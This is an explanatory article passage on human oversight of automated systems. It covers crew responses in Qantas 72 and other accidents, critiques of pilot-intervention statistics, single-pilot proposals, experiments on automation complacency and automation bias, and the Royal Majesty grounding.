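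The pilots never identified the fault. Messages kept scrolling and reappearing, so the pilots could not work through them, and alerts they could not silence distracted them. They believed the flight control system had fallen back to its most basic mode, but it was in an intermediate one. They called Qantas's maintenance centre in Sydney by satellite phone, where staff noticed that many of the messages involved the first data unit. The staff nevertheless suggested switching off one of the flight computers, which made no difference to the warnings. According to the ATSB, this type of fault continued until somebody shut the data unit down.

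The crew therefore had to manage the danger without knowing its cause. The captain flew and trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight, with the automatic thrust off. Fearing another pitch-down, the pilots diverted to Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport. They descended cautiously in wide turns, tested the flight controls while still above 10,000 feet, and lined up with the runway from about 28 km away. They landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

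The ATSB called the crew's response timely and appropriate. But it thought the design flaw was very unlikely to have been able to cause a worse outcome, so it rated the flaw's effect "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic". The flight control system left its normal mode three seconds after the second pitch-down began. The new mode lacked the protection against high angles of attack, which probably explains why there was no third pitch-down. The crew deserve credit mainly for disregarding false warnings and for planning as though the aircraft might dive again, which was sensible given what they knew.

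Qantas 72 is the only known case in which the flaw made an aircraft pitch down, in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister, the A340. That is within the limit of one in ten million hours for a hazardous failure, but a single event is statistically compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about one in five million hours to one in a billion. Airbus gave crews a procedure for dealing with the faulty data unit, then redesigned how the computers handle angle-of-attack data. The data units themselves are known to have failed in this way three times in 128 million hours of operation. One of the other two failures involved the same unit on the same aircraft, two years before QF72, and neither caused a pitch-down.

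### Fourteen accidents that could have been worse

Qantas 72 often appears in lists of flights that pilots saved. One list is in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a University of Michigan study for the FAA. The researchers chose 14 accidents between 1988 and 2018 that had ended better than expected. Most came from either an FAA database of lessons from accidents or the winners of airmanship awards from the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union. The researchers then used official reports, interviews and documentaries to identify how the crews had helped.

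Sarter and colleagues found that these crews went beyond routine flying in two ways. Some adapted a procedure that did not quite fit. After an engine broke up on a Southwest Airlines flight in 2018, the captain, worried about control, landed with less flap than the checklist specified. Other crews had no procedure to follow. When a British Airways Boeing 777 lost thrust just short of Heathrow in 2008, the captain partly retracted the flaps to stretch the glide, and the aircraft cleared an array of antennas before it hit the ground. Sarter and colleagues also credited the crews with staying calm and communicating well.

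An engine broke apart on Qantas 32, an Airbus A380, four minutes after the aircraft left Singapore on 4 November 2010. Unlike the captain of Qantas 72, the crew had plenty of time and help, because the aircraft was still controllable and had ample fuel, and five pilots happened to be in the cockpit. They spent about 50 minutes working through messages from the aircraft's monitoring system, which covered more than 50 failures. The second officer went into the cabin to look at the wing and saw fuel leaking from it. The crew then decided to stop transferring fuel between the wings, since they could no longer trust the fuel system. Like field operators in a nuclear plant, the second officer had checked the equipment in person, and what he saw helped the crew decide which of the computer's instructions to question. The aircraft stopped 150 metres from the end of the runway, and nobody on board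 was hurt.

On 27 December 1991, ice came off the wings of SAS 751, an MD-81, as it left Stockholm and damaged both engines, leaving the crew only a few minutes to respond. The captain throttled back the right engine when it began to surge, but an automatic system that nobody at the airline knew about opened the throttles again. The right engine failed, and the pilots did not notice that the left one was surging until it failed too. An SAS captain travelling as a passenger hurried to the cockpit and extended the flaps gradually during the descent, using a checklist he had once written for losing both engines. The flight's captain chose a field and clipped some treetops to slow the descent. The fuselage broke into three pieces, but all 129 people survived.

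Investigators of the SAS accident found that the pilots' lack of training in recognizing and correcting engine surges contributed to it, as did an automatic system they did not know about. The crew failed to correct the surges but handled the consequences very well. The Michigan study excludes crews' errors from its analysis by design. For example, it mentions that the pilots of an Aloha Airlines jet that lost part of its roof descended faster than the checklist advised for a damaged airframe, but does not analyze this.

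Twelve of the 14 accidents began with damage to the structure or with trouble in the engines or fuel supply. In another, a regional jet lost its air data computers. Qantas 72 was the only one in which faulty automation pushed a sound aircraft off its path. The study is good evidence that pilots can improvise when an aircraft breaks, but it provides much less evidence about how well they correct automation.

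The study may also give the Qantas 72 captain too much credit for improvising. It lists his decision to fly by hand "instead of engaging autopilot 2" as an example of reasoning without a rule to follow. According to the ATSB, the crew did engage the second autopilot, for 15 seconds. The captain said he then disconnected it because the procedure for unreliable airspeed required him to.

The more serious problem is that the researchers chose only flights that were saved. Fourteen rescues could have come from 15 emergencies or from 1,500, and the study would look the same. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019), describes a similar problem from the Second World War. Analysts mapped the bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from missions, planning to add armour where there were the most holes. The statistician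 Abraham Wald pointed out that they should armour the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. The report uses the story to argue that aviation learns too little from flights that go well, but the story also applies to the Michigan study, whose 14 flights resemble the aircraft that came back.

Sarter and colleagues compare three of their successes with two crashes in which the aircraft also lost all engine power. In one of the crashes, TransAsia 235 in 2015, a fault in an automatic system made one engine stop producing thrust shortly after take-off. The crew misdiagnosed the problem and shut down the other engine, which was working. Forty-three of the 58 people on board died. This is as clear a case of pilots facing faulty automation as Qantas 72, but here the pilots made the situation much worse. Neither the two failures nor the 14 successes can be used to estimate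 a failure rate, because all of them were hand-picked.

### Counting routine corrections

To estimate how often crews succeed, researchers would need to study ordinary flights as well as accidents. Kramer, who worked on a joint NASA and FAA simulator test, wrote that there was little or no quantitative data on how many accidents crews prevent. Pilots seldom report their own successes. The pilots Holbrook and colleagues interviewed could give examples of problems they had prevented, but they regarded handling routine disturbances as part of the job.

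The most quoted figure comes from a 2013 report by a government and industry working group on flight-deck automation. Holbrook and colleagues cite it as showing that 20% of flights have malfunctions that require the crew to intervene. Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023), in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning as Expected*, describe it more cautiously. The 20% comes from safety audits in which trained observers watch normal flights, and it counts flights on which a malfunction was a threat to managing the flight path. Such a threat does not necessarily mean that an accident is imminent.

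The working group also found that malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the accidents it studied, or about four of only 26. Malfunctions were therefore no more common in the accidents than on ordinary flights, although the two figures may be based on different definitions. This could mean that crews handle dangerous malfunctions extremely well, or that most malfunctions are not very dangerous.

In a set of slides, Holbrook used the 20% figure in what he called a "thought experiment". Airliners made 244 million departures worldwide from 2007 to 2016 and had 388 accidents. Suppose that human error played a part in 80% of the accidents and that pilots managed a malfunction on 20% of the other flights. Then

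accidents involving human error = 0.8 × 388 ≈ 310

flights on which pilots managed a malfunction = 0.2 × 244,000,000 ≈ 48.8 million

and dividing the second number by the first gives about 157,000. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) works the sum through to this result, and BALPA, the British pilots' union, presents it as a NASA study's estimate of how often pilots intervene to keep flights safe for every error that contributes to an accident.

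The division is correct, but it compares unlike things. It counts every malfunction that pilots managed, however minor, but only the human errors that ended in an accident. Pilots also make errors on flights that land safely, so a fair comparison would count either all errors or only the interventions that prevented an accident.

The second comparison requires knowing what share of malfunctions would have caused an accident if the crew had done nothing. Nobody has measured this share, and the table shows how much the answer depends on it.

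| Share of malfunctions that would have caused an accident | Accidents averted in ten years | Averted per accident involving human error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 48.8 million | 157,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 157 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 16 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 488 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 1 million | 49 | 0.16 |

Counting all 157,000 interventions as accidents averted would imply that a fifth of all flights would crash if pilots didn't intervene. If only one in 10,000 interventions averts an accident, pilots still avert about 16 accidents for each one that involves human error, which would be an impressive record. If the share is below about one in 157,000, human error contributes to more accidents than pilots avert.

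The other assumptions matter less. The 80% figure is the top of a 70% to 80% range that covers both civil and military aviation, and using 70% would raise the ratio from 157,000 to about 180,000. The 20% figure comes from a sample of observed flights and may not hold for airlines worldwide.

The sum also leaves out corrections unrelated to malfunctions, such as avoiding a storm or questioning an instruction from a controller. Sarter and colleagues cite an American Airlines study in which crews had to adapt a standard procedure on 42% of flights because of difficulties such as weather, air traffic control or a technical problem. But adapting a procedure does not always mean correcting an error. NASA researchers analysed more than ten million arrivals at 32 American airports and found that only 12.4% followed the published route and heights closely. Some crews may have left the route to avoid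 bad weather, but flight tracks alone do not show their reasons.

Holbrook and colleagues are right that a safety record built only from accidents makes pilots look worse than they are. Accident records include the errors that pilots failed to catch and leave out those they caught, so *d* in the earlier arithmetic looks too low. The figure of 157,000 makes *d* look too high, because it counts every managed malfunction as a catch.

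### Flying with fewer pilots

This dispute has practical consequences because some companies want to reduce the number of pilots. Holbrook and colleagues quote a 2016 plan for small urban aircraft in which Uber named pilot error as a leading cause of fatalities and concluded that operators would want full autonomy as quickly as possible. They object that this conclusion assumes human operators make flying less safe, when nobody has counted the accidents that humans prevent.

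For airliners, the more immediate proposal is to have one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests. Airbus and Dassault have worked on aircraft that could be flown this way. Long flights now carry relief pilots so that two people can always be on duty, and airlines would need fewer of them under the proposal. Supporters argue that cruise is usually quiet, that automation can take over more of the monitoring, and that the resting pilot can return if something goes wrong.

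Some experiments support them. According to Sarter and colleagues, when NASA researchers simulated emergencies, pilots' workload was not significantly higher with a reduced crew, in which one pilot was resting when the emergency began, than with two pilots on duty. Workload did rise when a single pilot had to manage throughout. In another study, pilots working in separate rooms performed about as well as pilots sitting side by side but were less sure who was doing what.

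But a second pilot also catches errors. In one simulator study, a pilot flying alone forgot to extend the landing gear and crash-landed. Pilots in two-person crews made similar mistakes, but their colleagues caught them. In the NASA work, 67% of two-pilot crews noticed a warning light showing that their airspeed readings disagreed before a more obvious alarm sounded, compared with 56% of reduced crews and 33% of single pilots. A third of the two-pilot crews still missed the light. The percentages match six, five and three out of nine, and if the groups were that small, the differences could easily be due to chance.

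A pilot returning from rest also has to catch up. In one NASA run, the pilot at the controls did not say which checklist items were complete, and the returning pilot wrongly assumed that some were. Half of the Michigan study's 14 accidents involved more than the usual two pilots, so those rescues are weak evidence that even two are always enough. The researchers may have found so many extra pilots, though, because they looked for flights with unusually good outcomes.

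A study of the proposal commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpit designs, nobody could adequately demonstrate that one pilot in cruise would be as safe as two. The risks included a lone pilot falling asleep or becoming incapacitated, the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken up, and the loss of cross-checking. The finding does not prove that such flights would be less safe, but in aviation the burden of proof is on those who want to remove a safeguard.

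The fault on Qantas 72 began in cruise, in clear weather, just after the first officer had left the cockpit for a break. He returned more than seven minutes after it began, when both pitch-downs were over. If the captain had been the only pilot on duty, he would have had to recover from the first dive and warn the cabin by himself. He might have managed both, but the passengers would probably have had less time to fasten their seat belts before the second dive.

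## Experiments on operators who stop checking reliable automation

A third of the two-pilot crews in NASA's simulator missed a warning light in plain view. They may just have been busy, but researchers have long suspected that people also pay less attention to equipment that has always worked. Experimenters have tried to measure this tendency, called automation complacency, since the early 1990s.

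### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that operators stop checking reliable automation. In two experiments, 40 non-pilots ran a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. In the first experiment they had three jobs: using a joystick to hold a drifting marker in the centre of a window, switching pumps on and off to keep the fuel in two tanks near a target level, and watching four gauges that showed the temperature and pressure of two engines.

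When an engine malfunctioned, a pointer moved away from its normal position. An automatic monitor was supposed to detect and correct the malfunction. If it failed, the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. Each ten-minute period had 16 malfunctions. For some participants, the monitor caught the same number in every period, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one period to the next.

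Participants whose automatic monitor had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while those whose monitor varied in reliability detected 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants watched the gauges without an automatic monitor, while still doing the other two tasks, they caught more than 70% of malfunctions, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017). In the second experiment, when the gauges were the only task, participants caught nearly all the monitor's failures whether its reliability varied or not.

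People could therefore recognize a failure when they were looking for one, but they missed failures when they also had to attend to the joystick and the pumps. High reliability can't fully explain why, because some people in the steady group had a monitor that missed almost half of all malfunctions. A monitor whose reliability kept changing may have given people a reason to keep checking. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes another experiment, in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the job by hand.

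The 33% detection rate covers only the malfunctions that the monitor missed. If that rate applied at both levels of reliability, the better monitor and its human supervisor together caught about 92% of malfunctions (87.5% + 12.5% × 0.33), well above what people managed by hand, even though complacency reduced the monitor's benefit. With the worse monitor the total was about 71%, roughly the same as by hand, so complacency cancelled out the benefit of having the monitor.

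### One failure in half an hour

Even the better monitor failed six times in every session, far more often than an operator would tolerate in a real aircraft or power station. Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman therefore ran another experiment, published in 1996, in which 36 students faced a single failure in 30 minutes. Of those who had all three tasks and an automatic monitor, 58% detected the failure, compared with 83% of those who did all three tasks by hand. Most of the students who had only the gauges to watch also detected it. More students noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten, which fits Bainbridge's warning about how soon people stop watching effectively.

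These percentages come from very few people. If each of the three groups had 12 students, and each student met one failure, then 7 students caught it with automation and 10 caught it by hand. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the result is worth taking seriously mainly because it agrees with the larger difference in the 1993 experiment.

### Pilots, controllers and where they look

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that experts become complacent too, not just students who have spent two hours with a simulation, and that simple practice does not overcome it. In one of the experiments behind this conclusion, air traffic controllers worked with an aid that warned them when two aircraft were on course to come too close. When the aid missed such a conflict, the controllers were less likely to notice it than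 when they worked without the aid.

Eye-tracking helps explain why operators miss automation's errors. Gouraud and colleagues cite several experiments in which operators looked less often at the raw information when automation interpreted it for them. Merritt and colleagues write that people who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the relevant part of the screen than people who caught them.

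Two research teams used the flight simulation to test whether people would catch more failures if the gauges were placed where they were already looking. One team superimposed the engine gauges on the window where participants were steering the marker, so that their eyes hardly had to move, but the participants still missed the failures. People can look straight at a gauge without taking in what it shows. Eye-tracking can therefore prove that someone did not check an instrument, but a recorded glance does not prove that they did.

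Practice may fail because people who practise with a reliable system mostly learn that it is reliable. Exposing them to failures during training seems to help, as does giving them back control from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which simulates the effect of returning control with an artificial neural network, treats that remedy as well established by experiment. Bainbridge had suggested much the same to preserve operators' skills.

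Some people may also be more prone to complacency than others. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online about their attitudes to monitoring automation and then how often they would check it in imaginary situations. The answers had a correlation of −0.42, so attitudes accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people said they would check. But both sets of answers came from the same survey, and people may not check real equipment as often as they say they would.

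### What happens while people wait

When automation takes over a task, people may turn the attention it frees to things unrelated to the job. Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew approaches in a simulator and were asked what they were thinking about. With more automation and nothing to do, the pilots thought more about unrelated matters, when they could have been planning the rest of the flight. Gouraud and colleagues suspect that complacency and mind wandering are closely linked, but say that either could come first. A pilot's mind may wander because the automation seems trustworthy, or the pilot may stop checking the automation because their mind has already wandered.

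Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to separate the effect of a long wait from the effect of a long session. Twelve people supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. Its altitude, speed, heading and flap readings constantly fluctuated slightly. When one reading changed markedly, participants had to recall whether the previous marked change had gone up or down. They were to approve the autopilot's action if the new change went the same way and reject it otherwise. The wait between marked changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds.

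People answered about a quarter of a second more slowly after the longest waits than after the shortest. During a long wait, their eyes moved less and rested longer in one place. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, which is usually a sign of tiredness. These different patterns suggest that disengaging from a task and becoming drowsy are separate problems, and that a supervisor could have either alone.

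Participants' answers were 90% correct, and accuracy did not fall with longer waits or more time on the task. That figure excludes about one change in ten, which participants did not answer. These omissions are the closest thing in the experiment to a missed failure, and because the analysis excluded them, it cannot show whether long waits made people miss changes altogether. The researchers also tried to predict from participants' eye movements whether their next answer would be fast or slow. Their best predictions were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a device that warned supervisors on this basis would be wrong about 44% of the time.

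*The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a recent commentary from the University of Chichester, argues that no one can be perfectly vigilant. If so, every supervisor will miss some failures, and missing one does not by itself show carelessness.

### How often should a person check?

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor instruments, made a related objection to the complacency experiments. Operators with other work sometimes have to look away. If a system rarely fails, it can be rational to check it only occasionally, and even someone who checks at the ideal rate will miss a failure that starts and ends between two checks. Moray concluded that researchers should not call operators complacent until they have worked out how often the operators should check and shown that the operators checked less often than that.

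A simple model shows what this involves. Suppose that failures occur at an average rate of *λ* per second and that each stays visible for *w* seconds. Catching one is worth *V*, and each look costs *c* because the person neglects other work. Someone who looks every *T* seconds, where *T* is at least *w*, catches a share *w*/*T* of the failures. Then

net benefit per second = (*λ* · *V* · *w* − *c*) / *T*

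In this model, occasional checking is never the best choice. If the expression in brackets is positive, the person should check more often, until *T* equals *w* and they catch everything. If it is negative, they should never check.

In the 1993 experiment, the better monitor failed twice every ten minutes and the worse one seven times. If each failure stayed visible for ten seconds, people had to look every ten seconds to catch them all, or 60 times in ten minutes. That is 30 looks per failure for the better monitor and about nine for the worse one, so checking a monitor was worthwhile only if catching a failure was worth more than that many looks. If it was worth more than 30, people should have checked both monitors equally often. Unless the experimenter tells participants how much a missed failure matters compared with a drifting marker, nobody can tell whether those who stopped looking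 made a mistake.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a model of ideal checking to data from a flight simulation with one automated task. It finds that the best checking strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. Participants with steady, highly reliable automation checked less efficiently than they should have, which supports the idea of complacency. But their checking became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse. They may have started with a poor strategy and slowly improved it.

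Other researchers avoid the problem by defining complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to manual ones. They can measure this shift before anything fails, so they do not have to infer complacency from the failure it is supposed to explain. But this definition can include sensible shifts of attention, while the word ordinarily implies a fault.

### A label or an explanation?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made a broader criticism in *Human factors and folk models*, arguing that complacency is a folk concept, an everyday word that researchers use as if it were a scientific explanation. Investigators who attribute a crew's failure to notice a problem to complacency have only restated that the crew failed to notice it. The explanation fits any such accident, and no evidence could disprove it.

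Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 to this criticism, which Dekker and his colleagues had also made of other terms such as "situation awareness". They argued that researchers can measure what such terms refer to and use them to make predictions that could fail. For example, the results of the 1993 experiment would have counted against the researchers' account if people had missed just as many failures when they had only the gauges to watch, or when the monitor's reliability varied.

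This is a good answer for laboratory experiments, but it is less convincing for accident investigations, because an investigator usually has a single crew and no comparison group, and already knows what the crew should have noticed. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, traced such difficulties to the habit of treating people as components of a work system. An investigator with this habit may write that the operator's attention failed, as a pump fails, without asking what the operator was trying to do at the time.

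### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Both sides have something to explain in the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 and ran aground near Nantucket Island at about 10.25 the next evening, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

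About 52 minutes after departure, the ship's GPS antenna cable came loose and the receiver lost its signal, according to the NTSB. The receiver then switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a position from the ship's speed and heading and ignores wind and current. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to recognize the mark. The autopilot therefore steered by the estimated position while wind and sea pushed the ship to the west-southwest. Travelling at 14 knots, the ship drifted off course by roughly half a mile an hour and was 17 miles off after about 33 and a half hours.

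The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes a series of clues that the crew missed or explained away. The BA and BB buoys in the table mark the shipping lane to Boston.

| When | Clue | What the crew made of it |
|---|---|---|
| From the first hour | The GPS display showed "SOL" and "DR", meaning no satellite position and dead reckoning | The officers knew what the letters meant but said they had not seen them |
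| Whole voyage | Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, gave an independent position | They treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed |
| 6.45 to 7.20 p.m. | The chief officer saw a target on radar but could not identify it by eye because of glare from the sunset | It appeared when and where he expected the BA buoy, so he reported that the ship had passed the buoy |
| About 8.30 p.m. | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing |
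| About 8.42 p.m. | A fishing boat called a cruise ship by radio and gave its position | Nobody is known to have answered |
| By 10 p.m. | The BB buoy had not appeared | The second officer thought the radar might have missed it, and told the master that he had seen it |
| After 10.10 p.m. | A lookout reported blue and white water straight ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report, and the ship sailed through it |

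The red lights were most likely on radio towers at the eastern end of Nantucket, about 30 miles from the shipping lane and not normally visible from it. The fishermen had meant to tell the ship that it was in an unusual place for a cruise liner. They said so to each other in Portuguese, but their call in English did not sound urgent. Someone interrupted to ask them to change channels. It may have been the ship's second officer, but the NTSB could not confirm this.

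The officers did check the ship's position, plotting it every hour, and the master asked five times in about five hours whether they had seen the buoys. He also came to the bridge and studied the chart and the radar map. But the plotted positions and the map both relied on the GPS, so these checks were no more independent than the Cambrian signallers' had been. An off-track alarm, set to 200 metres, relied on the same false position.

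The depth alarm could have provided independent evidence, but it had been left at zero when it should have been set to 3 metres on leaving Bermuda. At the correct setting, it would have sounded over two earlier shoals, according to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*. The radar could also have helped, but the second officer had reduced its range from 12 miles to 6 when he came on duty. After the ship suddenly swerved, the master switched on a second radar set to a 12-mile range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away, but the ship ran aground before the helmsman could turn it.

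The officers were fairly clearly complacent in Moray's sense if they did not compare the two navigation systems. The laboratory participants had only seconds to catch each failure, but the GPS error lasted for more than a day and kept growing. An officer who compared the systems once in a four-hour watch would have found them about two miles further apart each time. The navigator said he expected them to agree within a mile near Bermuda and within about 500 metres near the American coast. The comparison takes moments, and the officers had a ship full of passengers to protect, so it was worth making on any reasonable valuation.

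The chief officer testified that he compared GPS with Loran-C at 5 and 6 p.m. and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. That is hard to believe, because if the ship had drifted steadily, the gap at 5 p.m. would have been about 14 miles, and Loran-C should have put the ship to the west. When the master had the Loran-C receiver checked after the grounding, it was showing the correct position. The chief officer may have misread it or misremembered the comparison.

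Complacency explains the second officer's behaviour less well. He received the lookouts' reports, and he had some local knowledge because he had seen the buoys by eye and on radar on earlier trips through the lane. When the BB buoy did not appear, he said, he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He used the GPS to dismiss evidence that it was wrong, which is closer to automation bias than to a failure to look. By telling the master that he had seen the buoy, he took away the master's best reason to investigate.

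Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism applies to the first part of NTSB's verdict, which cites the officers' "overreliance" on the automation. That label doesn't explain why competent sailors trusted a receiver that had lost its signal. The design of the equipment explains more. When the receiver changed mode, it chirped like a wristwatch for a total of one second, then showed a few letters on a display about 8 by 9 centimetres. It had a switch for an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. None of the officers had worked with such an integrated system before joining this ship, and the second officer had begun standing watch alone less than three weeks earlier. NTSB looked beyond overreliance and also named poor training, design and procedures as causes.

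Tan and colleagues call this kind of problem *silent reliability degradation*. The automation gets worse without clear warning, and operators have to infer the change from occasional errors while they work. The radar target at 6.45 p.m., probably a different buoy, made this even harder for the Royal Majesty's officers because it seemed to confirm that the GPS was right.

### Railway signallers at work

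Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, watched people supervise reliable automation on ordinary days, whereas accidents show only supervision that has failed. British rail signallers use Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which follows the timetable, sets the route for each train and decides which late train should go first. It does not show in advance which route it will choose. Signallers can switch it off, but they usually let it run and step in briefly, for example by setting a route before ARS does.

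The researchers observed 21 signallers at eight workstations, all with at least five years' experience of ARS. Each observation took place at the same time of day and lasted 90 minutes, with an observer noting every five seconds what the signaller was doing. On average, the signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on matters unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading a newspaper. They spent most of the remaining time on planning and communication. These proportions varied widely between signallers, even at the same workstation with nearly identical traffic. Time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%, and time spent on unrelated matters from 4% to 66%.

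The signallers, however, kept checking. None left the workstation for as long as three minutes. They sat back and watched casually when little was happening, then sat up when they expected to have to make a decision. They often intervened after watching casually, so they had evidently been taking in what was on the screen. Their behaviour looks more like that of Moray's operator, who checks when it is worthwhile, than that of the participants who missed two-thirds of failures.

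Afterwards the signallers rated 19 statements about ARS. Those who had intervened least were more likely to say that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable and trusted it more, but rated its competence no differently from those who had intervened most. Ratings on one statement about reliability also differed between the two groups, but ratings of understanding differed more consistently. In earlier laboratory studies, reliability and competence had mattered most. ARS may have been reliable enough that signallers disagreed little about its reliability, so differences in how well they understood it mattered more.

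This comparison includes only eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. The two groups differed significantly on seven of the 19 statements. Chance alone would produce about one such difference, so the pattern is probably real, though answers to similar statements tend to go together, which weakens this evidence. The ratings also measure how well signallers think they understand ARS, which may differ from how well they actually do.

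A good understanding of the system could make complacency either less or more likely. The signallers generally agreed that ARS did well in normal running and badly during disruption, and knowing this helps a person judge when to pay attention. But the signallers who spent the most time on other things also found ARS easy to understand, and trusted its decisions more when they were unsure. The Royal Majesty's officers also said they understood the GPS display, but they missed what it was showing.

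Balfe and colleagues recorded how much the signallers intervened but not whether they were right to. A signaller who rarely steps in may know what ARS can handle, or may be overlooking delays it causes. A researcher could tell which by replaying the same traffic in a simulator, with and without each intervention, and comparing how late the trains ran.

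## Experiments on operators who follow wrong advice

Automatic Route Setting acts by itself unless a signaller steps in, but many other systems recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. In the laboratory monitoring experiments, the automation failed silently, so participants could only make omission errors. Wrong advice can lead to commission errors, even though it draws attention to the part of the system that needs checking.

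### A false engine-fire warning

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), studied professional pilots who were used to cockpits with computer displays. The pilots flew a simulator in which the automation failed to announce some problems and gave a false warning of an engine fire, which the other instruments contradicted. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the pilots said such a warning alone would not justify shutting down an engine, yet nearly all of them shut it down.

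That may have been a reasonable thing to do. If *p* is the probability that the fire is real, a pilot should shut the engine down when

*p* · (cost of ignoring a real fire) > (1 − *p*) · (cost of a needless shutdown)

If ignoring a real fire is 100 times worse than a needless shutdown, the pilot should shut the engine down whenever the probability of a fire is above about 1%. Normal readings on the other instruments make a fire less likely, but perhaps not less likely than that. The shutdowns alone therefore don't prove that the pilots relied too much on the warning, but the pilots also broke a standard they had set themselves, which is stronger evidence.

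Mosier and colleagues also found that when pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" signs that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. An investigator who asks a pilot what the instruments showed may therefore get a sincere but false answer. The testimony of the Royal Majesty's chief officer about Loran-C may be an example.

### Students with and without an aid

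To measure how much an automated aid changes people's behaviour, Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, compared students who had one with students who did not. She described the results in a report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* The 80 students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also pressed buttons when their aircraft passed certain points on a map and when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press.

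There were 100 events over eight short flights. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka had told the students who had the aid that it was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, compared with 0.18, or 3%, for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or 65%. One of the 39 students in this analysis followed none of them, and nine followed all six.

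The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 events out of 100, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They got about 11 more events right when the aid was right and about six fewer when it was wrong. But following the aid blindly would have produced 88 correct responses, so the students improved on it by less than one event. They corrected 5.6 of its 12 errors and got about five of the other 88 events wrong. In the earlier arithmetic, that makes *d* about 0.47 and *f* about 0.06, though some of the five were probably slips, not decisions to overrule the aid.

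The students made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average, they thought its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith does not explain the errors. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. However, they answered this question after the flights, so some may have been making excuses for a poor performance.

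### Not looking, discounting and looking without seeing

People who follow wrong advice when better evidence is available may never look at that evidence, may look at it but decide to believe the machine, or may look at it without taking it in. It matters which is most common, because a rule that makes people look at every gauge would help only those who don't look.

Skitka tried to find out whether people follow wrong advice because they don't look at the gauges or because they look but discount them. In the study, 200 students read written scenarios in three versions. In one, they were airline pilots whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The others involved a car with an oil problem and an overheating nuclear reactor. Skitka told the students how often the computer and the gauges were right, then asked what they would do. If people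 tend to discount gauges, the students should have favoured the computer when both sources were equally reliable. On average they did not do so in any version, and they mostly followed the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people who follow wrong advice in a simulator have usually not looked at the other source of information.

In the car and reactor scenarios, students showed a different preference, tending to side with whichever source indicated a need for action. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average in the reactor version was 0.36 when the computer indicated a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The false fire warning also indicated a need for action, while the normal gauge readings did not, so the pilots who shut down their engine may have done so partly because they preferred doing something to doing nothing.

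Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a simulation to test whether people look at a reading but fail to take it in. A written scenario cannot test this because it puts the contradictory reading in front of the student. Participants supervised a spacecraft's life-support system, which normally ran by itself. When a part failed, an alarm came on and an aid proposed a diagnosis, which the participant could accept or first check against the tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds, so the computer could record every reading the participant opened.

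Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, credit the way of scoring these records to a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey. The researchers first worked out which readings a person would need in order to confirm each diagnosis. Then

checking score = needed readings that the person opened before ordering the repair / all needed readings

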